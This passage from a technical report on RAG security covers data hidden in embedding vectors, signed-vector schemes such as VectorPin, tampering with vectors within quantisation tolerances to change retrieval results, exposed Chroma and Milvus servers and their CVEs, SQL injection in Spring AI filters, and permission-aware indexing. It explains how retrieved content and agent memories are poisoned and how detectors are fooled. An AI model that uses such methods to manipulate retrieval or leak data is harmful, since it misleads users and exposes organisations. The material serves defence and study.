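However, a rotation that small doesn't carry much data. The largest possible payload, a figure Help Net Security also gives, is 1,920 bytes per vector of 3,072 numbers, but at that level the vector no longer resembles the original and searches stop working. Keeping the similarity above 0.7 leaves room for about 290 bytes. The detectors also begin to flag larger payloads, because real texts occupy only some regions of the space and a big rotation moves vectors out of them. With only 27 clean vectors to learn from, the better detector scored between 0.86 and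 0.92 on payloads of 256 bytes per vector. On the medical text, it had 6,705 clean vectors and reached similar scores on payloads of 64 bytes.

An insider might hide less data per vector, since even 20 bytes in each of 10,000 would add up to 200 kilobytes, enough for a long list of passwords. An attacker who knows exactly how a detector works can also shape the changes to fool it. Wanger fooled a detector this way but did not test whether the resulting vectors could still carry a message.

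### What VectorPin signs

The same paper proposes a defence, VectorPin, which attaches a small signed record, or pin, to every vector. The pin contains a hash of the chunk's text, a hash of the vector, the name of the embedding model, the vector's length and number format, and the time. A checker later hashes the stored text and vector and compares the results with the pin. It reports separately whether the signature is invalid, the vector has changed, the text has changed or the model is wrong. Even the smallest rotation changes the vector's hash, so the check doesn't depend on the vector looking unusual. VectorPin would also detect a change from €150 to €1,500 in a chunk's text, even if the vector stayed the same.

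The private key should belong to the embedding service, which signs each vector as soon as it computes it. Wanger recommends keeping the key in a managed secrets store or a hardware module from which nobody can copy it. Programs that check pins need only the public key. They can check a chunk's pin before the chunk goes into a prompt, or check the whole database every night.

This arrangement has to keep the insider away from the signing step. The insider in the study can write to the ingestion software, and if that includes changing vectors before the service signs them, the pins will be valid and the hidden data will pass every check. VectorPin therefore protects vectors only after signing, and a company has to secure the earlier steps by other means. ThirdKey, Wanger's company, states this limit in its documentation. ThirdKey's *vectorpin 0.2.0* also labels the software alpha, and the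 second version of the protocol is incompatible with the first.

A pin doesn't cover the labels that a database uses to decide who may see a chunk, unless the company adds them to the signed fields. It also doesn't record which entry it belongs to, so someone could copy a chunk, its vector and its pin into another customer's collection, and the copy would pass verification. The protocol reserves optional fields for the record, collection and tenant to prevent this.

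Pins can't reveal a missing item, because if someone deletes a chunk together with its pin, all the remaining pins are still valid. Searches may then return worse results. To detect the deletion, the company needs a signed inventory of the whole collection. *V3DB* (Qiu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets a database operator prove that a search ran correctly over a fixed snapshot, without disclosing the data. Checking the proof takes milliseconds.

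### When the database compresses the vectors

Databases often compress vectors to save memory, and a pinned hash still works only if the original vector is kept. In Wanger's tests, the database Qdrant used 8-bit numbers for searching but kept the full vectors and returned those on request, so their hashes would still match. FAISS, a widely used search library, can instead apply product quantisation, which cuts each vector into pieces and replaces each piece with the nearest entry in a codebook of typical pieces. It then returns an approximation of the vector, whose hash would not match even if nobody had tampered with it. The approximation also damages hidden messages, though only as a side effect.

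A signature on a package of text and ready-made vectors shows who published it, but not that the vectors represent the text. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) studies offline devices that receive updates in such packages. It shows why it is dangerous to recompute each vector from its text and accept the stored vector if it is close enough. Requiring an exact match fails because computers round slightly differently depending on their hardware and how many texts they process at once. The check therefore has to allow some difference, and an attacker can alter the vectors by as much as it allows.

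How much an attacker gains depends on the margin, the difference between two angles:

margin = angle(query, runner-up) − angle(query, correct chunk)

If the checker accepts vectors that are off by more than the margin, an attacker can turn the second-ranked chunk's vector towards the query until that chunk ranks first. In the earlier two-chunk example, A is 25.8° from the query and B is 53.1°, so B would have to move by more than 27.3°. Real margins are much smaller. In one large set of questions, the median was 5.2° with one embedding model and 7.4° with another.

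The next table shows how much untampered vectors differ from the originals in each storage format, and what happens if the checker allows that much difference. The ranges cover five collections and two embedding models, and include only questions for which the correct text originally ranked first.

| Storage format | Largest honest error | Questions for which an attacker could change the top result |
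|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per number | 0.03° | 0–5.2% |
| 8 bits per number | 0.35–0.56° | 2–14.5% |
| 4 bits per number | 5.8–9.6° | 55–89% |
| Product quantisation | 23–40° | 99.7–100% |
| 1 bit per number | 41–47° | 100% |

These figures are calculated, and they assume an attacker who knows the question and changes only one vector. An attacker who could also move the correct chunk's vector away from the query would affect more questions. With the smallest tolerances, though, some of the changes would be harmless, because only a near-copy of a text could displace it. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis also carried out attacks. In one, they altered 60 vectors in a FAISS index of 57,638 documents that used product quantisation. All 60 passed the check, and the attacker's document came first for a quarter of the targeted questions. In another, on a Raspberry Pi, they added a note claiming that the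 requested information wasn't available and moved its vector towards the question. With a tolerance of 25.3°, wide enough to accept nearly all the unaltered vectors from a fast 8-bit version of the embedding model, correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. With a tolerance of 2.6° they fell only to 74%, because the note was about something else and its vector couldn't be moved close enough to the question.

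The simplest remedy is for the device to compute its own vectors and ignore the ones it received. This took the Raspberry Pi 73 seconds for 1,745 chunks. For compressed databases, the study proposes computing each vector again, compressing it in the same way and comparing the codes. If the codes differ, the checker accepts the stored code only if it is a neighbouring one and the checker's own result lies almost on the border between the two. It then replaces the stored code with its own. In the samples, this method accepted every unaltered vector and caught all 60 altered ones. The checker must get the codebook from someone other than the party it is checking.

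Changing to a new embedding model replaces every vector, so the company has to replace every pin too. It should check each chunk's text against its old pin before signing the new vector. Otherwise, if somebody changed the hotel limit last month, the altered text will get a valid new signature.

### Following the travel policy from file to model

Suppose the personnel department signs the travel policy as a PDF, so the signature covers that exact file. The ingestion software extracts the text, removes the page numbers and cuts the rest into chunks, none of which matches the signed file. To link each chunk to that file, the software would have to verify the PDF's signature, then sign a new record containing the file's hash, the chunk's hash and position, and the software version. Most companies probably don't create these records because search works with just a file name as a label, but anyone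 who can edit the database can edit that label.

The embedding step is the next weak point. Wanger surveyed seven vector databases and search libraries and found that, by default, none checked or recorded where a vector came from. VectorPin adds this protection, but its pin traces a vector back only as far as the chunk. For the earlier steps, Wanger suggests existing tools such as in-toto, which signs a record of each stage in a software process, and C2PA, which attaches a signed editing history to images and other media.

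Fine-tuning data is harder to trace to its source. When a contractor or a language model turns the policy into the question "Who has to approve a €180 room?" and the answer "A director", hardly any of the original wording is left to compare. Only a record made during the rewriting can connect the example to the policy. The developer can sign the finished training set and later the model, and these signatures help show that nobody has swapped the files. But the records can show only that the hotel example was in the training set, not whether a particular answer came from it.

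### What six government agencies advise

The US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* in May 2025 with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Companies that followed it would prevent many of these losses. The guidance recommends a signed database of changes where people can add entries but cannot alter old ones unnoticed. The owner signs the original data, and whoever makes a later change signs the new version. A cropped or resized image becomes a new entry with a note of what changed, and the same method works equally well for the chunks of a travel policy. Before each training run, the developer verifies the database's certificate and stops if the check fails.

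For web data, the guidance largely adopts the defences from Carlini and colleagues, including hashes for lists of web addresses and randomised or delayed snapshots. It warns that hashes can't solve the problem for general web crawls, because nobody has reviewed an original version to compare against. For those crawls, it suggests trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, and it advises organisations not to use such data if they can't check it properly.

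The guidance has no specific advice on embeddings, so a company that followed it fully could still store signed vectors that don't match their text. It also calls for signatures that can withstand quantum computers, which VectorPin's can't. Its suggestion to outnumber poisoned examples by adding clean training data now looks doubtful, because Souly and colleagues later found that dilution didn't stop a simple backdoor. An append-only record can also conflict with a person's right to have their data removed, and the agencies accept that some older material may need to be deleted.

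### Signed data can still be false

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key vouched for an item and that the item hasn't changed since, but not that the item is true or harmless. The agencies say that content credentials, the signed histories attached to media files, give context about a file's origin but can't establish whether its content is true. They also want suppliers to certify that their data contain nothing known to be compromised, which doesn't protect against poisoned data that the supplier hasn't noticed.

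A signature check would miss most of the attacks in the previous sections. A dishonest contractor can sign poisoned training examples with a genuine key. An ingestion service that signs everything it indexes will also sign a passage planted in a support ticket. An agent that signs its own memories will sign one planted by a stranger's email. In each case the attacker acts before the data is signed, so they don't need to break the signature.

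Signatures are more useful after someone has found a false item. If the €1,500 limit was signed with a particular employee's key, the administrator can find everything else signed with that key and stop accepting the key. The search is the same if someone stole the key.

A company can also limit what each key may do. In the system that Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested, one key could add a new chunk, but changing or deleting an existing one required signatures from several editors. These rules, together with checks on hashes, version order and revoked keys, blocked all 12 attempts to tamper with the structure of an update. A single stolen key could still add a false chunk beside the true one.

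The researchers also had a small language model screen updates for facts that contradicted the existing text. It scored 0.18 on the scale where 0.5 is guessing, because it tended to classify a near-copy with one changed fact as agreeing with the original. The altered hotel rule is such a near-copy, so the company would still need someone who knows the policy to read the change before signing it.

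## Vector databases left open to strangers

Most of the attackers described so far had to get a document, a message or an edit into the system. If a vector database answers requests from the internet without a login, a stranger can skip that step and give it commands directly. In April 2025 the security company UpGuard searched the internet for exposed installations of Chroma, a popular open-source vector database. It could reach 1,170 of them, and 406 returned data to anyone who asked (UpGuard, 2025).

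### What the open databases held

Chroma sorts documents into collections. UpGuard requested a list of collections from the server at each address, then requested the data in each collection. The other 764 databases either denied access or contained no data. UpGuard concludes that about a third allowed anonymous access, but the true share may be higher because an empty database can also be open.

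Most of the 406 databases were experiments that held little of value. About 60% had more than one collection and 32% had at least five, which suggests that somebody was working with them. The largest number of collections in one database was 4,315. Several databases held descriptions of flats and hotels to rent in and around India, which a chatbot would give to any visitor anyway. A company that helps online shops rank in search results had loaded its customer-support chats into another so that its chatbot could reuse the answers. The most notable leak exposed personal information about people in Canva Creators, a programme run by the design company Canva.

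UpGuard also demonstrated that a stranger could upload misleading documents, remove correct ones, and replace others with documents that sent users to an attacker's website. Deletion makes this more dangerous than the planted passages in PoisonedRAG, which have to outrank genuine ones. If a stranger deletes the chunk with the €150 hotel limit and adds one with a limit of €1,500, there is no correct chunk left to outrank, so defences based on voting can't help.

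UpGuard only read from other people's databases, so it didn't measure how many also allowed changes. Probably most did, since a server without authentication can't restrict changes to its owner.

### Later counts

*ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth* (Tonglet, 2026) reports that 73% of the Chroma servers listed on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, ran version 1.0.0 or later. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41683* gives a total of more than 4,500 servers from FOFA, a similar search engine. That total is almost four times the count in UpGuard's earlier survey, but the number of open databases may not have grown that much, because the search methods differ and neither newer figure shows how many servers return data without a login.

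Other vector databases have the same problem. LeakIX's *What We Found Scanning the Internet in 2026* (2026) describes an open Qdrant database with more than a hundred pages of internal documents about uranium mining. LeakIX, which scans the internet for exposed systems, also looks for Weaviate and Milvus, but it gives no totals for any of them.

### Chroma's default settings

Before version 1.0.0, Chroma's built-in login was off by default. Chroma Cookbook's user guide, *Chroma-native Auth (Legacy)*, recommended that administrators enable it on any public-facing server. On March 1, 2025, a month before UpGuard's survey, version 1.0.0 rewrote much of the software in Rust and dropped the built-in login, according to Chroma's *Migration*. An administrator who upgraded and kept the old login settings might reasonably have assumed that they still worked. The Cookbook now warns that those settings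 don't secure the new versions.

By default, a current Chroma server also accepts connections on every network address its machine has. A firewall or private network can still block strangers on the internet, but if neither is in place, nothing else stops them from connecting.

Chroma's reset command, which wipes a whole database, has been off by default since 2023, so it is harder to run by accident. But a stranger on an open server can still delete collections one at a time.

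### Three flaws that let strangers past a login

Three flaws in Chroma and Milvus, another open-source vector database, let strangers in even with a login switched on. The numbers that start with CVE come from a public catalogue of software flaws.

| Flaw | Control that failed | What a stranger could do | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milvus, CVE-2025-64513 | Proof of identity | Create, read, alter and delete | Before 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 | 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 |
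| Milvus, CVE-2026-26190 | Login missing on one port | Create, read, alter and delete, and manage accounts | Before 2.5.27, and 2.6.0 to 2.6.9 | 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 |
| Chroma, CVE-2026-45829 | Order of the checks | Create, read, alter and delete, by taking over the server program | Python server, 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 | No fixed release as of October 25, 2026 |

#### A header that anyone could write

Requests to a web service carry headers, labelled fields that the sender fills in. The vector database Milvus treated one header as proof that the sender was entitled to access, although any stranger could include it. NVD's *CVE-2025-64513 Detail*, a November 10, 2025 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says this gave the stranger full administrative access. Administrators who couldn't upgrade immediately could set up a gateway in front of the database to remove the header from every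 request.

#### A second way in

A port is a numbered channel on which a machine accepts connections. Milvus used one port for ordinary requests and another, open by default, for monitoring. OSV's *GHSA-7ppg-37fh-vcr6* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, explains that the monitoring port also accepted the full set of database commands without a login, even when an administrator had enabled authentication on the main ports. A stranger could add or delete data, create accounts and change passwords. A debugging page on the same port required a password, but the default was easy to guess.

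Administrators who had promptly dealt with the header flaw were still exposed to the one described in OSV's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026), published in February. It affected every version before 2.5.27, including 2.4.24 and 2.5.21, and the 2.6 series up to 2.6.9. Anyone who had chosen 2.4.24 in November therefore had to move to a newer series to get a fix. Upgrading wouldn't necessarily remove an account that a stranger had already created, so administrators should also check the list of accounts.

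#### Code that ran before the login check

Chroma's flaw is more serious because it gives a stranger control of the server program as well as the data. Someone who asks to create a collection can choose the embedding model, which the server downloads from Hugging Face, a public repository. Some models come with code, and the same person can instruct the server to run it. Chroma's Python server did all this before checking whether that person was allowed to create a collection.

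Tonglet showed that the attacker's code ran before the server rejected the request, and that it could reach the stored data and any passwords or keys available to the server. A stolen key might also open other services the company uses. Because the server did reject the request, the attack looked from the outside like a failed attempt.

Melvin Lammerts of the security firm Hadrian tested Chroma version 1.5.9 on May 19, 2026, with the server set to require a login. The server refused an ordinary anonymous request but ran the test code in a malicious one (Lammerts, 2026, *CVE-2026-45829*). The attack needs two optional software libraries on the server, and Lammerts says most companies that run their own Chroma servers have them installed.

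Tonglet's figures show that more than 73% of exposed Chroma servers run version 1.0.0 or later. ThaiCERT's *Critical ChromaDB Vulnerability Could Allow Attackers to Take Over Servers* (2026) misreports this as the share running vulnerable versions. Some of them run the newer Rust server, which the flaw doesn't affect.

### Whether Chroma has fixed the flaw

Tonglet's employer, the security company HiddenLayer, tried to reach Chroma four times between February 17 and April 16, 2026, then published the flaw on May 18. A later advisory from HiddenLayer (2026) still records no response. Lammerts instead says that HiddenLayer reported the flaw in November 2025 and that Chroma acknowledged it in December. HiddenLayer's dates are probably more reliable, but on either account Chroma had at least three months' notice.

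GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) listed no solution in mid-June. On October 25, Chroma's release page still showed 1.5.9, the version Lammerts had broken into, as current. A related flaw, which can only be exploited after logging in, also affects 1.5.9, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026) listed no fix for it in September.

Tonglet recommends switching to the Rust server or letting only trusted machines connect. Most administrators who switch will need to restrict connections too, because Chroma no longer provides a login for the Rust server. The Python server can still require a login, as Lammerts's test shows, but the login doesn't stop this attack.

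### Where the login belongs

A database can lack a login by design. UpGuard recalls that Elasticsearch, a widely used search database, once had none because the web application in front of it was expected to handle logins.

There are some reasons not to require a login for a vector database. A company's travel assistant can identify the employee asking a question, but the database usually can't, because every query comes from the assistant. A database password would be a single shared one in the assistant's settings, so it wouldn't stop an employee from seeing a confidential annex on executives' allowances. Chroma can also run inside another program with no network connection, where a login would be pointless.

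The principle works only if nobody else can reach the database. A stranger who connects to it directly bypasses the application's login. UpGuard's survey shows how often administrators fail to prevent this, and Elasticsearch's developers eventually changed their default because data leaked so often. UpGuard mentions the change only in passing and gives no figures, so it is unclear how many leaks the change prevented.

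LeakIX argues that blaming users is too easy, because many AI tools come with no login or with default passwords that people copy from tutorials. This is persuasive, since people who don't know a default is dangerous are the most likely to keep it.

Yet the three software flaws show that a database login isn't enough either. The next table compares a database login with a gateway that requires its own login. The table's judgements follow from how each flaw works; nobody has tested them as a set.

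| Case | Login in the database | Login at a gateway in front |
|---|---|---|
| Open Chroma databases | Would have stopped strangers | Would have stopped strangers |
| Milvus header | Strangers bypassed it | Would have stopped strangers |
| Milvus monitoring port | Didn't cover that port | Would have worked only if the administrator also closed or guarded the port |
| Chroma model loading | Ran too late | Would have stopped strangers |

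The gateway does better in this comparison, which is why Lammerts recommends one. But the comparison covers only strangers on the internet. An attacker who has already broken into another machine on the company's network may be able to connect to the database from there without going through the gateway. The database's own login may then be the only barrier left.

So a company needs both, and the software could make that easier. A new database could accept connections only from its own machine until the administrator sets a password. The Milvus advisory recommends a similar default for the monitoring port, which would stay closed to other machines unless somebody opened it. Developers who want to connect from another machine would need a few minutes to set this up.

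### Evidence of tampering

Researchers at UpGuard and LeakIX read real companies' documents in open vector databases, so other outsiders could have done the same. There is much less evidence that anyone has changed documents in such a database. UpGuard's changes were a demonstration, and its survey reports no database that a stranger had altered.

The Milvus advisory calls the monitoring-port flaw "actively exploitable" because search engines list many exposed servers, but that means only that an attack is possible. Positive Technologies states, in one sentence in a vulnerability database, that attackers are exploiting the Chroma flaw. Even if that is right, someone who takes over a server may want its passwords or computing power rather than its documents. Lammerts noted that the Chroma flaw wasn't on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use, but that was only a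 day after HiddenLayer published it.

There may well have been little tampering, since most of the databases UpGuard opened contained nothing worth changing. But an owner could easily miss any that occurred. Without a login, there are no account names to record, so a log can show at most which internet address a change came from. A missing passage also produces no error message.

An administrator who finds that a database has been open should therefore rebuild the index from the original files instead of searching for suspicious chunks. This is easy for the travel policy if the personnel department still has the PDF. It is much harder for an agent's memories, because the database may hold the only copy.

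## Permission filters on search and deletion

A login controls who can connect to a database, but not which documents each person can find in it. Many companies limit this with metadata filters, which make the database return only the chunks whose stored labels meet a condition, such as "department is HR". Two weeks before a financial firm was due to give its employees an assistant built this way, the security company SecureLayer7 found that any employee could get around the filter, and that one request could delete everything the assistant searched. The flaw was in Spring AI, a framework that Java developers use to connect their programs to language models and vector databases.

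### How a department name became a command

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-22730 SQL Injection in Spring AI's MariaDB Vector Store* (2026) explains the flaw. The firm kept its policy and compliance documents in MariaDB, a general-purpose database that can also search vectors. Programs send MariaDB commands in SQL, a language that uses quotation marks to show where a piece of text begins and ends. When Spring AI turned a filter into SQL, it put quotation marks around the department name but didn't check whether the name already contained any.

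If it did, MariaDB ended the name there and treated the rest as part of the command. A user could therefore add an alternative condition that is always true, and every document would pass the filter. Programmers call this SQL injection. The usual precaution is escaping, or marking such characters so that the database treats them as ordinary text.

SecureLayer7 reproduced the flaw with three documents:

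| Document | Department | Normal search for HR | Search with altered filter | Deletion with altered filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR policy | HR | Returned | Returned | Deleted |
| Confidential budget | Finance | Not returned | Returned | Deleted |
| Engineering documents | Engineering | Not returned | Returned | Deleted |

A real search would still return only the chunks closest to the question, but an HR analyst could get the budget figures just by asking about them. The assistant would include them in an ordinary answer, with no error message. Deletion isn't limited to the closest chunks. Spring AI used the same filter to choose which rows to delete, so the altered condition matched all of them, and the firm would have had to reload every document.

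The test program also took the department from the user's request, so an HR analyst could have entered "Finance" without any injection. According to SecureLayer7, the firm's own code followed the same pattern and had no other permission check, so fixing Spring AI wouldn't have been enough to keep the departments apart. A safe program looks up the department from the employee's login and ignores any department named in the request.

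### Why Spring AI needed repeated fixes

SecureLayer7 reported the flaw on December 31, 2025. Eleven weeks later, Spring (2026), which maintains the framework, released fixes for it and a closely related flaw. Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) describes how logged-in users could bypass filters that separate customers or roles. SecureLayer7 explains that the PostgreSQL and Oracle versions had inherited the unsafe code from a shared component.

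More fixes followed:

| Published in 2026 | Flaw | Unescaped input | Database or store | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 | CVE-2026-22730 | Filter values | MariaDB | 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 |
| March 17 | CVE-2026-22729 | Filter values | PostgreSQL and Oracle | 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 |
| March 26 | CVE-2026-22744 | Filter values | Redis | 1.0.5 and 1.1.4 |
| March 26 | CVE-2026-22738 | Filter keys | SimpleVectorStore | 1.0.5 and 1.1.4 |
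| April 27 | CVE-2026-40967 | Filter keys and values | Several, including PostgreSQL, Oracle and Couchbase | 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 |
| May 8 | CVE-2026-41705 | Document IDs | Milvus | 1.0.7 and 1.1.6 |
| June 12 | CVE-2026-47835 | Special characters in filters | Elasticsearch, OpenSearch and GemFire | 1.0.9 and 1.1.8 |

The first fix changed the shared component so that the code for each database had to supply its own escaping. This stopped developers from inheriting the unsafe version by accident, but it couldn't ensure that their own escaping was correct. Nine days later, Spring's *RediSearch Query via Unescaped TAG Filter Values in RedisVectorStore* (2026) reported the same mistake in the Redis code.

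The change also covered only a filter's values, such as "HR", but not its keys, such as "department". Some applications let users supply both. Spring's *SpEL Injection via Unescaped Filter Key in SimpleVectorStore* (2026) describes a more serious result, in which an attacker could use the key to run code on the server.

Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026) covers several databases in which neither keys nor values were properly escaped. The security company Tenable had reported the problem two weeks after the first fix. In Tenable's *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* (2026), a test database held five documents from three customers. A normal request for one customer returned that customer's two documents. With an altered key, the same request returned all five documents, and a deletion request deleted them all.

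Part of the cause was that Spring AI wrote the PostgreSQL filter condition in JSONPath, a language for searching structured data, and put it inside quoted text in an SQL query. The code did not escape single quotation marks because they have no special meaning in JSONPath, but in SQL they end the quoted text, which left the query open to injection.

Spring AI's Milvus code built a deletion filter from document IDs without checking them, so a malicious ID could destroy other data, according to Spring's *CVE-2026-41705* (2026). Deleting by ID can therefore look safer than it is, because the developer doesn't write the filter. Spring (2026) had already reported a flaw involving document IDs in Cosmos DB in April, and Spring's *CVE-2026-47835* (2026) added three more databases in June.

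So Spring AI had to escape keys, values and IDs correctly for at least ten databases, and one mistake was enough for an attacker to exploit. Some mistakes were oversights. Spring's *RediSearch Tag Injection in RedisChatMemoryRepository Allows Cross-Conversation Data Exposure* (2026) describes a function that skipped the escaping used by three others in the same file. The omission could expose the messages in every stored conversation. The Canadian Cyber Centre's *Spring security advisory (AV26-842)* (2026) lists versions 1.0.9 and 1.1.8, which had fixed the June flaw, among those with new vulnerabilities in August.

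Placeholders are more reliable than escaping. The program sends the database a command with blanks in it and supplies the values separately, so the database never treats a value as part of the command. Spring AI's MariaDB code already used placeholders for the query vector and the distance limit, and SecureLayer7 thinks this made reviewers assume that the whole command was safe. A placeholder can't stand for an entire condition, but the program could build the condition itself, accept only keys from a fixed list, and use a placeholder for each value.

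For companies that couldn't upgrade immediately, SecureLayer7 (2026) recommended accepting only values from an approved list, which is easy when the values are departments. SecureLayer7 also says that nothing in Spring AI's interface indicated that developers had to check the values themselves. GCVE's *CVE-2026-22730* (2026) records a US government assessment that found no known attacks using the MariaDB flaw, but the assessment was made the day after Spring disclosed the flaw.

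### Filtering after the search

Even a correct filter is hard to combine with a vector index, because an index such as HNSW links vectors by similarity, not by who may read them. The simplest method is to search the whole index and then remove whatever the user may not read. Suppose a role may read 1% of the items, and permission is unrelated to how closely an item matches the query. A top-10 search then yields

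10 × 0.01 = 0.1

permitted items on average, and 90% of searches yield none at all (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). To get ten permitted items, the software has to fetch about

10 / 0.01 = 1,000

items. Even then ten is only the average, and nearly half of searches would find fewer. Fetching about 1,600 would be enough 95% of the time.

Whether a user is allowed to read an item is usually related to how high it ranks in their search. HR staff mostly ask about HR matters and are allowed to read many of the closest matches, so the software can fetch fewer items. It has to fetch more when someone asks about another department's business, because items they aren't allowed to read fill the top results.

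*HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,000 as a typical upper limit on the candidates that databases such as PostgreSQL's vector extension consider in one search. At that limit, a role that may read 0.1% of the items would get one result on average instead of ten.

Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, a Chinese-language article on vector-database security, recommends checking permissions first and ranking only the permitted chunks. If the application instead searches a shared index and then removes other customers' results itself, the database has already returned text the user may not see, and a programming error or careless logging can expose it.

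### Filtering during the search

The software can also apply the filter while it follows the links in the index. If it refuses to visit forbidden vectors, it soon runs out of paths. In an index with 32 links per vector, a role that may read 1% of the items can use only

32 × 0.01 = 0.32

of those links on average, so most permitted vectors have no permitted neighbour. The search could pass through forbidden vectors without returning them, but it would then spend most of its time on vectors that the user can't see.

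An index called ACORN gives each vector many more links, so that enough remain usable after filtering. Another, Filtered-DiskANN, adds links between vectors that share a label. Both work with any kind of label, but long lists of links take up memory. If a user is permitted to see only 1% of the vectors, each vector would need 3,200 links to have 32 permitted ones.

### A separate index for each role

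If each role has its own index, every item in it is permitted and a search needs no filter. This is much faster for narrow roles. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, fitted a formula to search times on one kind of HNSW index:

search time = 0.0821 log₂ n + 0.1159 e + 2.311

Here n is the number of vectors in the index and e is the number of candidates that the search keeps. With a million vectors and 100 candidates, the result is 15.5. If the role may read only 1% of the vectors, the search needs 10,000 candidates to stay equally accurate, and the result rises to about 1,163. If the permitted vectors have their own index of 10,000 items, the result is 15.0. Assuming the formula holds for such long candidate lists, searching the separate index is almost 80 times as fast, though its smaller size accounts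 for very little of the difference.

A database with a separate index for each role must store each shared document once for every role that may read it. In the three collections that Han and colleagues tested, these role indexes held between 5 and 15 times as many vectors as the original collection. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, indexes for each user's exact combination of roles could take more than 50 times the memory of role indexes while cutting search time by less than half.

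### HoneyBee

HoneyBee, Zhong and colleagues' system, is a compromise between one shared index and a separate index for every role. It starts with a single index and repeatedly splits the largest one. Each split moves one or more roles to a new index with all the documents they may read, and copies any documents that roles on both sides share. HoneyBee chooses the moves that should save the most search time relative to the extra memory they use, and stops at a memory limit set by the administrator. The administrator also sets a minimum accuracy, measured as recall, and HoneyBee estimates how many candidates each search needs to reach it.

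All of a role's documents stay in one index because search time grows only with the logarithm of the index's size. The base-2 logarithm is about 20 for a million documents and about 19 for half a million. Splitting a role's million documents into two equal indexes would therefore nearly double this part of the work, from 20 to 38.

For each query, HoneyBee searches the indexes that cover the user's roles and filters every result by permission. The separate indexes only make searches faster. If HoneyBee put a document in the wrong index, the filter would still keep it from people who may not read it.

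Tests of HoneyBee used a million rows of Wikipedia text, with 1,000 simulated users and 100 roles. HoneyBee was up to 13.5 times as fast as PostgreSQL's built-in filtering of a shared index, and used 1.24 times the memory. It ran at a similar speed to separate indexes for each role and needed 90.4% less additional memory.

These results probably come from the most favourable of the simulated organisations, a hierarchy in which separate role indexes took 3.5 times the memory of a single index. HoneyBee added 0.24 times the single index's memory, which is 9.6% of the 2.5 times that the role indexes added and matches the reported saving. Users in that organisation could read only 3.6% of the documents on average. A company whose employees can read most documents should expect a smaller gain.

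### Grouping documents by who may read them

Han and colleagues (May 2026) divide the data more finely. Their system, VEDA, first groups vectors by the exact set of roles that may read them. Documents for HR alone form one group, and documents for both HR and Finance form another. It then copies some groups into others whose roles may all read them, so that each search covers fewer groups. When it has used up its storage allowance, it merges small groups, even if a role then has to search an index containing vectors it may not read.

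VEDA does not index groups of fewer than about 3,000 vectors, because comparing the query with every vector is faster at that size. It first searches the groups that contain only permitted vectors. It then makes a quick search of each mixed index and continues only if that index might hold a closer match than those found so far. In at least 68% of cases it could stop after the quick search.

The team tested VEDA on a million image vectors, two million vectors from a text collection called PAPER, and 212,404 Amazon book reviews. There were 64 to 87 roles, with permissions simulated from a benchmark of organisational access rules. This table shows how much each method stored and the lowest recall it reached on the images, as the researchers varied how many queries matched data that the role could read:

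| Method | Vectors stored per original vector | Lowest recall |
|---|---|---|
| One shared index, filtered afterwards | 1 | 0.90–0.93 |
| ACORN with extra links | About 1 | 0.94–0.97 |
| HoneyBee | About 1.1 | 0.90–0.93 |
| VEDA | About 1.1 | At least 0.99 |
| Separate index for each role | 11.4 | At least 0.99 |

A lighter version of ACORN found fewer than 40% of the correct items. On average, VEDA answered queries 13 times as fast as HoneyBee on the images, 43 times as fast on PAPER and 9 times as fast on the book reviews. It was also 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, which builds indexes for the filters users have needed most often.

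The comparison with HoneyBee may be a little unfair, because Han and colleagues gave HoneyBee less extra storage than it had for its best result. VEDA's advantage also depends on narrow permissions. When the researchers simulated users with several roles, they kept an additional shared index and used it for anyone who could read more than 80% of the data. In those tests, VEDA performed about as well as SIEVE.

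VEDA took between 77 and 1,339 seconds to prepare its groups for the images, depending on the storage allowance. A simplified version, EffVEDA, took 2 to 4 seconds and answered queries nearly as fast, so it suits a company whose permissions change often.

### When somebody loses permission

How much harm an out-of-date copy of a permission can do depends on the type of change and the design of the index.

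If an employee leaves HR, HoneyBee only has to change the record of which indexes that employee's searches use. If HR loses access to a document, HoneyBee has to find and remove the copy in HR's index, unless another role that uses the index still needs it. Until the copy is removed, HoneyBee's filter keeps HR staff from seeing the document, as long as the permission table is up to date.

VEDA is more exposed because it doesn't filter results from groups that should contain only permitted documents. If an administrator revokes HR's access to a document but a copy stays in such a group, HR staff can still find it. Han and colleagues leave continuous updating after such changes to future work.

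A final check in the source system would greatly reduce the risk. Before the text goes into the prompt, the application could check there whether the user may still read each of the ten results. This would take ten lookups instead of a search through a million permissions. If the user could no longer read three of the results, the application would fetch more. The check would add a short delay and would fail if the source system were offline, so the company would have to decide whether the assistant should then refuse to answer.

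This check can't help someone who has just gained access to a document, because the search may not find it until the index is updated. Withdrawn documents can also remain searchable. Eric found that a model kept using a document after it was withdrawn because nobody had rebuilt the index.

### Keeping customers apart

Tenants, the customers who share a database, are easier to separate than roles because competing companies rarely need the same documents, while departments often do. If tenants share no documents, their separate indexes hold as many vectors in total as one common index would, which removes the main objection to separate indexes. Zilliz, the company behind Milvus, makes a similar distinction in *Building Secure RAG Workflows with Chunk-Level Data Partitioning*, saying that modern vector databases separate tenants effectively but are less effective at enforcing rules for individual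 users within a tenant's data. Yalamarthi and Pappachan also find that vector databases don't fully support such detailed rules.

A shared index with tenant labels is simpler to run than separate databases, especially for a service with thousands of small customers. But one mistake in the filter can expose or delete everyone's data, as in Tenable's test. If each tenant had a separate database and password, the same mistake would affect only one customer. A service could use separate databases for large or sensitive customers and a shared one for the rest. Some researchers also separate tenants by transforming their vectors.

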